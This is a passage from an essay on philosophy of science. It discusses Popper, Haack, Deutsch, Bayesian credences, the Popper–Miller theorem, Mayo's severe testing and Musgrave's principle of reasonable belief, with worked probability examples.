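Popper also held that we can learn about thinking by studying theories, but can't learn about theories by studying the people who think of them. *Classic Text in PI Epistemology without a Knowing Subject* (2013) quotes his view that studying World 3 (theories and arguments) can throw an immense amount of light on World 2 (thinking), "but the converse is not true".

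Scientists' expectations are sometimes relevant to judging a theory. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by watching for slight changes in the brightness of a faint light. The American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory in 1904 and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that was essential to the experiment. The measurements continued as before. Wood had tested the observers, and the result counted heavily against the theory of N-rays. Popper could reply that "They see what they expect to see" is itself a theory, which others can criticise in the usual way. That is true, but it is a theory about World 2, the world of mental states, and it affected the standing of a theory in World 3, the world of theories and arguments.

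The philosopher Susan Haack has argued since 1979 that epistemology, the theory of knowledge, cannot do without the knower. One of her arguments concerns Popper's own *fallibilism*, the view that we may be wrong about anything. Migotti (2018), in *From Fallibilism to Foundherentism*, explains why this view is hard to state without mentioning people. It can't mean that every statement could be false, because 7 + 5 = 12 could not. If it means that any given statement may, for all we know, be false, then nobody knows anything, which is scepticism. Haack instead makes fallibilism a claim about people, who can make mistakes even in arithmetic, as when they miscalculate a bill.

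Popper's rules of method raise the same difficulty. "Do not protect a theory from refutation" is an instruction, and only people can follow instructions.

In *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, written in 1980, Haack (2019) adds that we depend on one another for most of what we know. She believes that whales are mammals, though she may have no direct evidence. Other people have the evidence, or rely on others who do. A theory of knowledge that deals only with logical relations between statements leaves out how people decide whom to rely on.

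Haack also questions Popper's advice that scientists should entertain their theories without believing them. Someone can consistently believe a theory and be ready to give it up, since people do stop believing things. She grants that existing beliefs can make unfavourable evidence harder to recognise, but observes that this argument for Popper's advice comes from psychology, which he wanted to keep out of his account of scientific method. Scientists who have put years into a theory will also probably believe it whatever philosophers recommend. She therefore thinks it safer for different scientists to believe different theories, so that each is alert to the faults in the others'.

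Popper could accept much of this. He wrote in 1970 that a dogmatic scientist has an important role, because those who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. In Haack's account, belief is useful because it makes people persistent. Popper most wanted to deny that a theory gains anything from having believers, and her account doesn't imply that it does. But she is right that he cannot describe inquiry, or even state his own fallibilism, without mentioning people who make mistakes and learn from each other.

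Joseph Agassi, a former research assistant of Popper's, defends the phrase "epistemology without a knowing subject" by reading it more narrowly. He wants to dismiss only an ideal subject, a perfect processor of evidence who stands outside history and culture and always draws the right inductive conclusion. He keeps actual scientists, with their problems and imperfect methods. This view is better than Popper's slogan suggests, and Haack's arguments don't refute it. It is also milder than Popper's own claim that objective knowledge is independent of anybody's belief, not merely of a perfect reasoner's.

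### To whom a flaw is apparent

Deutsch writes that scientific method is not about anyone's beliefs. In the next sentence he asks people who are aware of a theory, and want to improve it, to look for its flaws. His definitions of a bad explanation and a problematic theory also use the words "seems" and "apparent", and things seem or appear to somebody. A reader may therefore suspect that his account still relies on belief but calls it something else.

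He can't just delete the word "apparent", because nobody has a list of the real flaws in our theories. Scientists can work only on the flaws they think they have found, in the hope that some are real. Others are not, as an example from optics shows. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted his wave theory of light for a prize of the French Academy of Sciences. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, thought that light consisted of particles. He deduced from Fresnel's theory that there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc, because waves from all round the edge travel the same distance to that point and so arrive in step. He thought this was absurd, but François Arago then did the experiment and found the spot.

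Poisson was wrong to think he had found a flaw in the wave theory, but his deduction from it was correct and became one of the best-known arguments for the theory. Arago could use the deduction without agreeing with Poisson about what it showed. Nor did Poisson have to be sincere, since a friend of Fresnel's who believed the wave theory could have raised the same difficulty to see how Fresnel would meet it.

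Rahman and colleagues suggest a more exact account of who the "somebody" is. They treat an argument as a game between a Proponent, who states a thesis, and an Opponent, who attacks it under fixed rules. For example, the thesis might be "If *A* and *B*, then *B* and *A*". The Opponent attacks by granting "*A* and *B*", and the Proponent answers "*B* and *A*". If the Opponent demands either half of that answer, the Proponent can demand the same half of "*A* and *B*" from the Opponent and then repeat what the Opponent said. The Opponent can't object to their own statement, so they lose. A particular Proponent, whom they call Karl, might blunder, but whoever takes that side has a winning strategy. They conclude that objectivity comes from moving from Karl to an arbitrary player, not from removing the players.

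This fits Poisson's deduction well, since anyone who follows the mathematics can check it, but it fits his verdict less well. No rules like those of a game determine whether a bright spot in a shadow is absurd, or whether a theory with random events leaves something unexplained. Such flaws are apparent only to particular people at a particular time, and others may disagree.

Deutsch's method can allow for this, because "This theory does not account for that" is one more conjecture. The method requires a judgement that is itself open to criticism. The person who makes the judgement will usually believe it, in the ordinary sense, but cannot offer that belief as a reason for it. If Poisson had said only "I am convinced that there is no such spot", Arago would have had nothing to test.

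A person's belief can also matter to others when it is one of the facts a theory is about, as Blondlot's expectations are in the explanation of N-rays. Similarly, if a single observer reports a flash in the sky, astronomers want to know whether the observer believes the report, but only because a lie is one possible explanation of it. If they conclude that the observer was sincere, they still have to ask what the observer saw.

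## Whether theories can have probabilities

Popper and Deutsch leave the strength of a scientist's belief out of their accounts of method, but many other philosophers and statisticians think it should be the main subject of such an account. On the *Bayesian* view, a rational person has a degree of belief, or *credence*, in every theory they consider. A credence is a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), and evidence raises or lowers it according to a rule. If this is right, science does more than eliminate guesses, because a successful test can make it rational to believe a theory more strongly.

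### Credences and Bayes' rule

Bayesians require credences to obey the probability calculus. A common argument for this uses bets. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. If they treat credences as fair prices, they will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 20p whatever the weather.

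The rule for learning from evidence comes from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. For a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*, it is

*P*(*h* | *e*) = *P*(*e* | *h*) × *P*(*h*) / *P*(*e*)

Here *P*(*h*) is the credence in *h* before learning *e*, often called the *prior*, and *P*(*h* | *e*) is the credence afterwards.

For example, an engineer knows that a cable has a break in one of its ten sections and thinks each section equally likely. Let *h* be "The break is in section 1 or 2", so *P*(*h*) = 0.2. A test at the midpoint then shows *e*, that the break is in the first five sections. The engineer's prior for this was *P*(*e*) = 0.5. Since *h* entails *e*, *P*(*e* | *h*) = 1, and Bayes' rule gives *P*(*h* | *e*) = 1 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Counting gives the same answer, since *h* covers two of the five remaining sections.

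The same arithmetic applies to a scientific law and an observation that follows from it, and it explains why Popper was right to value risky predictions. When *h* entails *e*, learning *e* multiplies the credence in *h* by 1/*P*(*e*). If everyone already expected *e*, with *P*(*e*) at 0.95, a credence of 0.2 rises only to 0.21. If *P*(*e*) was 0.25, it rises to 0.8. King makes this point with the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. A successful risky prediction has a large Bayes factor.

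Costa explains that Bayes' rule also penalises ad hoc rescues. Suppose theory *A* implies that a dial will read 43. Theory *B* has an adjustable constant, so it can fit any whole number from 1 to 100, and it gives no reason to expect one reading more than another. If the dial reads 43, the odds shift by a factor of 100 in favour of *A*, because that reading had a probability of 1 under *A* and 1/100 under *B*. Setting the constant to 43 afterwards does not undo this shift, because that version of *B* was one of a hundred equally likely versions and so had only a hundredth of the credence in *B* before the measurement.

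This penalty resembles Deutsch's third mark of a bad explanation, that people could adapt it to account for anything. But it applies less directly to the Persephone myth. The myth and the tilt theory both imply that winter comes once a year in Greece, so Greek winters do not favour either. A Bayesian who wants to dismiss the myth without checking the seasons in Australia has to give it a low prior.

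Bayesians can also go further than logic when a prediction fails. Suppose an astronomer has a credence of 0.9 in a theory *T* and 0.6 in the background knowledge *B*, and treats the two as independent. *T* and *B* together entail a prediction, which still has an even chance of coming true if either is false. The astronomer then observes that the prediction fails.

1. The probability that *T* and *B* are both true was 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the probability of failure was (1 − 0.54) × 0.5 = 0.23.
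2. The probability of failure with *T* true and *B* false was 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18. The credence in *T* is now 0.18 / 0.23, or about 0.78.
3. The probability of failure with *B* true and *T* false was 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03. The credence in *B* is now 0.03 / 0.23, or about 0.13.

So the astronomer should mostly blame the background knowledge. Costa thinks this kind of reasoning resolves the difficulty Duhem raised. It does give a definite answer where logic alone gives none, but the answer depends on the priors. An astronomer who started with 0.6 in *T* and 0.9 in *B* would mostly blame *T*.

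### Content against probability

Popper accepted the probability calculus but thought it showed that scientists should not look for probable theories. If one statement entails another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. "All planets move in ellipses" entails "Mars moves in an ellipse", and it could be false in many more ways. Someone who wanted only high probability would do best to say that Mars moves along some path, which is certain and uninformative. Popper concluded that because scientists want theories with high content, "we do not aim at high probability".

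In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) consider this much less controversial than Popper's other objections to Bayesian reasoning. Their example is a medical trial. The hypothesis that the treated and untreated groups have exactly the same expected outcome is precise and easy to test severely, but it often has a probability of zero whatever the data, because it specifies a single value in a continuous range. The hypothesis that the expected outcomes differ by some amount then has a probability of 1, but a doctor learns almost nothing from it.

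In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* Popper went further and argued that every universal law has a probability of zero in an infinite universe. If each swan independently has a probability of 0.99 of being white, the probability that a thousand swans are all white is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and it approaches zero as the number of swans grows. The weak point is the assumption of independence, which implies that seeing a million white swans makes no difference to what one should expect of the next. A Bayesian can reject this assumption because it rules out learning from experience.

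The simpler argument about content is correct, but Bayesians can want more from a theory than high probability. A patient with stomach pain would rather hear that there is a 0.8 probability of appendicitis than that something is certainly wrong. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1967 that inquirers should weigh the risk of error against the value of information, using probabilities to measure the risk. Popper's argument therefore works against making probability the goal of science, but not against using it to measure one thing that matters about a theory.

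Popper had another objection, which concerns priors. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ both entail *e*, then learning *e* multiplies both credences by the same number, so

*P*(*h*₁ | *e*) / *P*(*h*₂ | *e*) = *P*(*h*₁) / *P*(*h*₂)

Evidence of this sort never changes which theory is more probable, however much of it comes in. Popper called this result "shattering". Martin and colleagues adapt one of his examples. Let *h*₁ be "All swans are white" and *h*₂ be "All swans are black, except in Raleigh, where they are all white". However many white swans observers count in Raleigh, the count won't favour *h*₁ over *h*₂. Popper also compared Newton's theory with Einstein's on the evidence available in 1917, but this is a poor example because Mercury's orbit already favoured Einstein's.

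The obvious answer to the swan example is that the observers should leave Raleigh. Deutsch would agree, because he too thinks a result that both theories explain cannot decide between them. But nobody takes *h*₂ seriously even before the observers leave. Deutsch would say this is because *h*₂ is a bad explanation, since someone could make the same exception for any town, whereas a Bayesian would say it has a low prior.

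We cannot use the evidence from Raleigh to decide which prior is better, and using earlier evidence only moves the question back to earlier priors. In a passage from *Realism and the Aim of Science*, quoted in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, Popper imagined a machine that learns regularities in a stream of coloured balls by counting them. He thought such a machine could work well if its builders had adjusted it to the kind of law that held in its small world, but he denied that anyone could find out by induction whether they had adjusted it correctly. Choosing a prior is an adjustment of this kind, so Bayes' rule can describe how to learn from experience without solving Hume's problem of induction.

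### The Popper–Miller theorem

Popper conceded that evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis. But in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, published in *Nature* in 1983, he and Miller argued that the rise is never inductive. They acknowledged that such proofs had a poor record.

They began by splitting the hypothesis into two parts. Any *h* is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "*h* or *e*" and "*h* or not-*e*". For the cable, "*h* or *e*" means that the break is in one of sections 1 to 5. "*h* or not-*e*" means that it is in section 1 or 2 or in the second half, and so not in section 3, 4 or 5. Both are true only if the break is in section 1 or 2, which is the hypothesis *h*.

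| Statement | Sections it allows | Before the test | After the test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 1, 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| *h* or *e* | 1 to 5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| *h* or not-*e* | 1, 2 and 6 to 10 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The changes in the probabilities of the two parts always add up to the change in the probability of *h*, because *P*(*a* and *b*) = *P*(*a*) + *P*(*b*) − *P*(*a* or *b*). At least one of the two parts is true whatever the facts are, so the last term is 1 before and after the test.

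The change in "*h* or not-*e*" is never positive:

1. The statement is false only if *e* is true and *h* is false. So its prior probability is 1 − *P*(*e*)(1 − *P*(*h* | *e*)).
2. Once *e* is known, "*h* or not-*e*" is true only if *h* is. So its new probability is *P*(*h* | *e*).
3. Subtracting the old probability from the new one gives −(1 − *P*(*h* | *e*))(1 − *P*(*e*)).

For the cable this is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. The result is negative unless *e* was certain already or makes *h* certain.

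None of this is in dispute. The argument against induction depends on how Popper and Miller interpreted the parts. "*h* or *e*" follows from *e*, so they thought that any support for it was deductive. They described "*h* or not-*e*" as "all of *h* that goes beyond *e*", because it is the weakest statement that yields *h* when added to *e*. If they were right, evidence always counts against the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. They called this completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of probability.

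The cable example makes their reading look natural. Once the engineer knows that the break is in the first half, the further information in *h* is that the break isn't in section 3, 4 or 5. The test has made it more likely that the break is in one of those sections.

### What goes beyond the evidence

The disputed premise is that "*h* or not-*e*" contains everything in *h* that goes beyond *e*. Many consequences of a hypothesis follow from *e* and "*h* or not-*e*" together, but from neither alone. For example, "All swans are white" implies "The next swan will be white", which in any ordinary sense goes beyond the swans already observed. But "Either all swans are white, or some observed swan was not" does not imply it, because that statement would be true if one observed swan and the next swan were both black.

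Evidence can support such predictions by raising their probability. Suppose a bag contains either only red balls or equal numbers of red and black ones, and someone considers these possibilities equally likely. They draw a ball, put it back and draw again. Let *e* be "The first ball is red" and *n* be "The second ball is red". Before the first draw, *P*(*n*) = 0.75, and the probability that both balls are red is 0.625. If the first ball is red, the probability of *n* rises to 0.625 / 0.75, or about 0.83.

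The theorem also applies to *n*. The probability of "*n* or *e*" rises by 0.125 and that of "*n* or not-*e*" falls by 0.042, which accounts for the increase of 0.083 in the probability of *n*. But somebody betting on the second ball only wants to know whether the first ball should affect what they expect of the second, and it should, however the probability divides into parts.

Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* describes how Popper and Miller answered examples like this in 1987. They granted the facts but replied that the critics had not found a case of positive support in which hypothesis and evidence had no deductive connection. In the bag example, *n* and *e* both entail that at least one ball is red. They also challenged believers in induction to find a better account of what goes beyond the evidence.

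This reply sets a condition that no case of induction could meet. *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* points out that two statements have no consequences in common, apart from logical truths, only if each follows from the denial of the other. So "The second ball is red" would have no deductive connection with "The first ball is red" only if the second ball had to be red whenever the first was not. A statement that is certain if *e* is false can only become less probable, or stay certain, when we learn that *e* is true. The theorem is therefore trivially true and has little to do with learning from experience.

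*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) makes a related point about how the negative number arises. If the support for *h* is the sum of the support for two parts, and one part gains more than *h* does, the other must lose. In the cable example, *e* gains 0.5 and *h* gains only 0.2, as one would expect when the evidence proves *e* but merely favours *h*, so the remainder must be −0.3.

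Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, attacked the other half of the argument. He denied that support for "*h* or *e*" is purely deductive just because *e* entails it, and compared two sets of credences:

| Statement | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 0.6 |
| *h* or *e* | 0.7 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| *h* or not-*e* | 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 0.6 |

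The logical relations between *h* and *e* are the same in both cases, and the probability of "*h* or not-*e*" falls by the same amount. Yet *e* supports *h* in Case 1 and counts against it in Case 2, so something other than deduction must make the difference. Popper and Miller could reply that *e* proves "*h* or *e*" in both cases, and that its probability rises by different amounts only because people started from different credences. But this concedes Eells's point, since those credences do not come from the logical relations.

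A less successful objection is that the theorem counts evidence as support for hypotheses it refutes. If *h* were "The break is in section 6", the midpoint test would refute *h* and still raise the probability of "*h* or *e*" from 0.6 to 1. Intellectual Mathematics replies that this is not absurd, because a false theory can have true parts. Someone who guessed section 6 would still be right that the break was not in sections 7 to 10. Similarly, evidence that space is not Euclidean refutes Euclid's geometry as a description of space, but not the theorems that can be proved without his postulate about parallel lines.

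So the theorem does not show that probabilistic induction is impossible, and most philosophers who have written about it reject the disputed premise. But the bag example also shows that a Bayesian needs prior assumptions. The first ball is relevant to the second because the person thinks that both come from the same bag and that it may contain only red balls. Someone who was certain that the bag was half black would learn nothing about the second draw from the first. Hume would ask why anyone should think that the world resembles the bag.

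### Deutsch on negations and false theories

In *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science*, Deutsch objects to combining the claim that science aims to increase our credence in true theories with the claim that rational credences obey the probability calculus. His objections do not depend on how evidence changes a credence.

His main argument compares a theory with its negation. Let *T* be the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun. If *T* has a probability of *q*, its negation has a probability of 1 − *q*. But "Nuclear fusion does not power the sun" isn't an explanation. If *T* has some amount of whatever science tries to maximise, its negation has none, so that quantity cannot be a probability.

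One objection is that negative facts are often worth knowing, such as Michelson and Morley's famous failure to detect the ether. Another is that the negation of *T* covers all the rival explanations of sunlight, such as burning and gravitational contraction. Deutsch has a good answer to the second objection, which is that a collection of incompatible explanations doesn't explain anything. Someone who knows only that one of them is right doesn't know why the sun shines.

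But Deutsch's argument shows only that the value of an explanation is not a probability, which is less than the title of his essay suggests. A Bayesian can agree, and say that a credence of 0.99 in *T* measures how confident people should be that fusion powers the sun, not how much the theory explains. Deutsch has refuted the claim that science aims only at high credences, much as Popper did with his argument about content, but he has not shown that people shouldn't have credences in theories.

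The argument does suggest that probability may be the wrong measure of how well evidence supports a theory. Martin and colleagues propose a measure based on *possibility* instead. The possibility of "*a* or *b*" is the larger of the possibilities of *a* and *b*, not their sum, and the support for a statement is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. Suppose all ten sections of the cable are fully possible. "The break is not in section 7" has a probability of 0.9 because it covers nine of the ten cases, but its support is 0 because a break in section 7 is fully possible. On this measure, if a theory has any support, its negation has none, which is what Deutsch asked for.

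Deutsch's other arguments rely on our best theories being false. General relativity and quantum theory contradict each other, so their conjunction has a probability of zero. Yet Deutsch says this conjunction "embodies some understanding of the world" and is better than nothing. He also expects scientists to eventually replace all our fundamental theories. If so, we should already believe the negations of those theories, but these contain hardly any of our knowledge of physics, even though they are true. Our deepest knowledge is in the false theories.

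Bayesians usually reply by changing what the credence is about. They can give a low credence to Newton's theory and a high one to the statement that Newton's theory is approximately true for slow bodies in weak gravity. "Quantum theory is approximately true of atoms" and "General relativity is approximately true of planets" are also compatible, so their conjunction can have a high probability.

This reply works well if "approximately true" means that the theory's predictions are nearly correct. Even for Mercury, Newton's theory gets the turning of the orbit wrong by only about one part in twelve million of a full circle per orbit. But saying that certain predictions are nearly correct doesn't explain why they are. If "approximately true" means instead that the world is nearly as the theory describes it, the reply needs an account of what it is for a theory to be close to the truth. Popper's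 own account failed, and philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. It is also unclear in what sense Newton's force acting across empty space is close to Einstein's curved spacetime, which has no such force.

So Bayesians can have high credences in much of what people use physics for, but the explanations themselves remain a problem for them. Deutsch has a similar difficulty, because he thinks that both theories are false but that we rightly expect their predictions to hold in every experiment anyone currently proposes. He denies that this expectation is a credence, since he defines expectation in terms of problems. A Bayesian will wonder why someone who expects a result, and would plan an experiment around it, does not also have a high degree of belief in it.

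### How a jury weighs evidence

Deutsch thinks people have become used to redescribing all thought in terms of probabilities. His example is a jury that disagrees about whether a defendant is guilty beyond reasonable doubt. On a Bayesian description, each juror has a credence in the defendant's guilt, and the jurors disagree about its value or about how high it must be to convict. Deutsch says the jurors actually tried, or should have tried, to explain the evidence and judge whether every explanation that clears the defendant is bad. He says the same about civil cases, in which a court decides "on the balance of probabilities".

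In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a puzzle that supports Deutsch's account. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom have paid. The organisers pick a spectator at random and sue him for the price of a ticket, with no evidence except these numbers. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501, but few people think that the organisers should win. On Deutsch's account, this is because "he bought a ticket" explains his being there perfectly well, and nothing in the evidence makes it a bad explanation.

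In other cases, jurors need numbers. Suppose that DNA from a crime scene matches the defendant, that one person in a million has a matching profile, and that ten million other people could have committed the crime. About ten of those people should also match, so if there is no other evidence, the defendant is only one of about eleven suspects, and a prosecutor who said that the chance of innocence was one in a million would be wrong. Without this calculation, jurors could mistake "someone else with the same profile did it" for a desperate excuse.

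Deutsch can accept this, because the numbers in the example are frequencies in a population, not degrees of belief. They are part of the theory of how a match can come about, and a juror who ignores them misjudges that explanation. But they don't determine how to combine the match with the testimony of a witness who is fairly sure of having seen the defendant. Jurors can use Bayes' rule to combine the two if they can put a number on the witness's reliability. Under Deutsch's method, they would instead argue about which account explains both the match and the testimony. Real juries do argue in this way, and they probably wouldn't do better by inventing numbers. Still, the DNA case shows that an explanation can seem bad just because people haven't done the arithmetic.

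### Whether Bayesian method contains Popper's

Bradley thinks that Bayesians don't have to choose between their method and Popper's, and describes Bayesian theories as logical strengthenings of Popper's methodology. Popper rejects a theory when falsifying evidence turns up, and a Bayesian can do the same by rejecting *H* on finding evidence *E* such that *P*(*E* | *H*) = 0. Bradley thinks that a Bayesian can also adopt what Deutsch says about explanations, and can say more about evidence that favours a theory without proving it, about which a Popperian can say very little. So a Bayesian can solve any problem that Popper's method can, by using "the Popperian bit of their theory".

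The claim is right about outright falsification. When scientists observe evidence that is impossible if *H* is true, Bayes' rule reduces the credence in *H* to zero. But if Popper's view includes the claim that no credence in a theory has any authority, adding credences contradicts his view instead of strengthening it. Bradley could reply that he means only Popper's instructions to scientists, which one can follow while rejecting Popper's philosophy. Even then, being "stronger" is not simply an advantage, because by the probability calculus, a method that asserts everything Popper's does and more is less likely to be correct.

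Deutsch's additions are harder to fit into a Bayesian method. One example is the theory, discussed above, that every possible result of an experiment happens, each to a different copy of the observer. As Bradley explains, this theory gives any result a probability of 1, so on the standard Bayesian definition every result confirms it. On Deutsch's method, a long run of the same result refutes it if a rival theory explains the run. A Bayesian who simply added Deutsch's rules could therefore find that the same run both confirms and refutes the theory. They could avoid this by changing the evidence from "This result happened" to "I saw this result", which may have a lower probability on the theory. But this is one of the questions Bradley says remain unclear, so a Bayesian cannot simply rely on the Popperian part of their method here.

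Costa proposes to unite the two views more closely by treating falsification itself as a Bayesian process. On this account, theories are models that give probabilities to the data, and scientists eliminate a model when its probability becomes negligible compared with a rival's. One advantage of this reading is that it fits Popper's later remarks that scientists reject a theory only when they have a better one. It also agrees with Deutsch that a theory without a good rival can't be refuted, and it provides a measure of how decisive a test was, which Popper never did satisfactorily.

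The drawback is that the probabilities of the models on the list have to add up to 1, however bad the models are. Suppose there are two models with equal priors, and the data have a probability of one in a billion under the first and one in a trillion under the second. The first then gets a probability of 0.999. Any scientist looking at the data would suspect that both models were wrong, but the comparison doesn't show this.

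King writes more bluntly that "Popper was wrong", because evidence commonly changes rational confidence in a hypothesis without conclusively proving or refuting it. This describes how scientists talk and how his robot Adam revised its hypotheses, but as an argument against Popper it assumes what it needs to show, since Popper denied that evidence gives such confidence any rational basis. King also recognises that all the available models may be false, in which case the probability can concentrate on the one closest to the truth even though it is false. He therefore wants machines to check whether the most probable model fits the data well enough, which is very much in line with Popper's method.

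### Testing models without credences in them

For some statisticians this check is the most important part of their work. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that the most successful uses of Bayesian statistics don't support the view that science is induction by Bayes' rule, and fit better with a sophisticated form of the method of hypothesis and test.

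For example, suppose a hospital models its daily admissions as varying at random around a constant average. A statistician uses Bayes' rule to estimate the average from a year's records, then simulates a thousand years of admissions with the fitted model and compares them with the real year. If the real year has far fewer admissions on Sundays than any of the simulated years, the model is wrong about something, and the statistician looks for a better one.

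The credences in this procedure are about the average, which is a quantity inside the model. The statistician doesn't need any credence in the model itself, and would usually admit from the start that it is false. Gelman and Shalizi point out that checking and revising a model falls outside Bayesian confirmation theory, and that theorists have sometimes discouraged statisticians from doing it for that reason. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Popper's view that theories should face repeated and strong tests significantly influenced Gelman.

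This undermines Bradley's picture of a Bayesian method that includes Popper's as a part. Gelman and Shalizi's view is nearly the reverse. They use Bayes' rule to work out what a conjectured model implies, then test the model. Their view doesn't rule out having a credence in a model, but much of the practical success that people cite in favour of Bayesian philosophy doesn't depend on having one.

Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, uses probability to describe tests and does without credences. On her definition, a claim is severely tested to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found flaws in it if there were any. She says this expresses in modern statistical terms an idea that Popper promoted but "never cashed out".

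For instance, suppose a factory claims that fewer than 10% of its lamps are faulty. An inspector tries one at random, and it works. That is a poor test, because if 10% were faulty, a single lamp would still work nine times out of ten. Now suppose the inspector tries thirty and they all work. If 10% or more were faulty, the probability of all thirty working would be at most 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. The claim has passed a severe test, because if it were false, the test would have had at least about a 96% chance of exposing that.

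The severity depends on how the inspector got the result. Suppose that 10% of the lamps are faulty, and that the factory tests a hundred batches of thirty and reports only a batch with no faults. The factory has about a 99% chance of finding at least one such batch. The thirty lamps in the report look just as good as before, but the procedure was almost certain to favour the factory. A Bayesian who knew about the other batches would also discount the report. Mayo thinks the main purpose of statistics is to discover this sort of problem.

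It can be hard to know how severe a test was. Many scientists now publish a plan before collecting data, so that others can see whether they chose their analysis to suit the results. Rubin (2025) argues that publishing a plan does not help others assess severity in Mayo's sense if the scientists may depart from the plan when the data seem to call for it. Severity in that sense depends on how a procedure would perform over many repetitions, and nobody knows in how many of them the scientists would have departed from the plan.

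Mayo (2006) also complains that Popper's followers recommend theories that have survived severe tests, but never show that any of their tests are severe, and feel bound to deny that such tests are reliable. A Popperian can answer that "This test would probably have exposed the flaw" is a conjecture like any other. In the lamp example, it depends on the inspector having chosen the lamps at random, which somebody can check. This seems a fair answer, and it lets Popperians use Mayo's calculations without thinking that they justify the claim.

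Bayesians object that a claim can pass a severe test and still be improbable. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) argues that surviving a severe test warrants accepting a hypothesis only if the test is powerful enough relative to the hypothesis's prior probability. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 substances, only one of which works, with a test that passes every substance that works and 5% of those that don't. About 51 will pass, so a substance that passes has only about a 2% chance of working.

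Mayo replies to such arguments that being well tested and being probable are different aims, and that people can keep both for different purposes. In the laboratory, anyone choosing a substance to develop would want to know about the 2%. But that figure comes from knowing how many of the 1,000 substances work. For a theory such as Einstein's, no one has a comparable collection of theories in which to count the true ones, so its prior is itself a guess.

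## Whether it can be reasonable to believe an unjustified theory

Einstein's theory of gravity has survived a century of tests. If Hume was right, those tests do not show that it is true, or even probably true. Popper's followers accept this, but they disagree about what it means for someone who believes the theory. Musgrave thinks it is reasonable for that person to believe it. Miller holds that neither guesses nor refutations have any justification, and that being rational does not require it. Deutsch sides with Miller when he denies that anybody accepts a theory in any sense beyond conjecturing it.

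Both sides can quote Popper, because his position shifted, as Volker Gadenne shows in an essay in Cheyne and Worrall's *Rationality and Reality* (2006). In 1963 Popper wrote that a theorist chooses the hypothesis most worth discussing further, without thereby accepting it. By 1972 he thought that critical discussion could give sufficient reasons for claiming that the best-tested theory seems to be the one nearest to the truth. In 1979 he called such remarks slightly incautious and said he had only been appraising the state of the discussion.

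### Believing a theory and the theory believed

Musgrave agrees with Hume that observed cases never entail a law, but he thinks it can be reasonable to believe something one cannot justify. For theories, as for perception, he distinguishes what someone believes from the act of believing it.

For example, in the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes most peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. Doctors had usually blamed stress and acid. In trials over the next decade, ulcers seldom returned in patients whom antibiotics had cured of the infection. On Musgrave's view, these trials give a doctor a reason to believe the hypothesis, because they could have exposed it as false and did not. This reason supports the act of believing the hypothesis without showing that the hypothesis is true or probable.

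The French philosopher Blaise Pascal gave a reason of this sort when he argued that people should believe in God because they stand to gain so much if God exists. This may be a reason for believing, but it is not evidence that God exists. According to Mayo's essay in the Cheyne and Worrall volume, Musgrave cites this argument, known as Pascal's wager, as a precedent but calls it unsavoury. Surviving criticism seems a more respectable reason, because critics are trying to find out whether the hypothesis is false, whereas a reward for believing has nothing to do with whether the belief is true.

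Musgrave's principle is roughly this:

*It is reasonable to believe a hypothesis, at a given time, if and only if it has by then withstood serious criticism better than its competitors.*

Mayo objects to the "only if" in Musgrave's principle. Suppose patients tolerate a harsh treatment better if they believe they can will their disease away, although nobody has ever managed to. It might then be reasonable for a patient to believe something that has failed every test. Musgrave can exclude this case by limiting the principle to what he calls cognitive reasons, but he needs to explain what makes a reason cognitive if it isn't evidence for the thing believed.

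If two hypotheses have done equally well, people should suspend judgement and test further. Musgrave has weaker requirements for perception and testimony, which we may trust unless we have a specific reason not to. Children who believe in Santa Claus because their parents told them about him are being reasonable, and so were the generations who believed that the earth stands still because their teachers told them so. Discovering that such a belief is false does not show that it was unreasonable to hold it. Musgrave even accepts that students with bad teachers may reasonably believe that induction is valid.

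For Musgrave, "reasonable" describes a person's believing something in particular circumstances. He thinks this answers the sceptic. Sceptics have excellent criticisms of attempts to prove our beliefs, but in his view they do not criticise the beliefs themselves. For instance, they have not shown that bacteria don't cause ulcers.

### What kind of claim the principle is

Musgrave thinks his principle is more than a definition. One can't deduce "It is reasonable to believe this hypothesis" from "This hypothesis is the best corroborated" alone, but one can if one adds the principle. So the principle must contribute something that the meanings of the words do not.

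Schramm disagrees, and compares this argument:

1. Jones is male.
2. All males are bachelors.
3. Therefore Jones is a bachelor.

The second premise contributes to the argument only because it defines "bachelor" badly. If the first premise had been that Jones is an unmarried man, the conclusion would have followed without the second. Schramm suspects that Musgrave's principle is likewise an inadequate definition of reasonable belief. If it were a substantive claim, it ought to be testable by experience, and it isn't. Schramm holds that nobody can rationally believe an untestable claim about the world, and that Musgrave never explains how an "epistemic" principle differs from such a claim.

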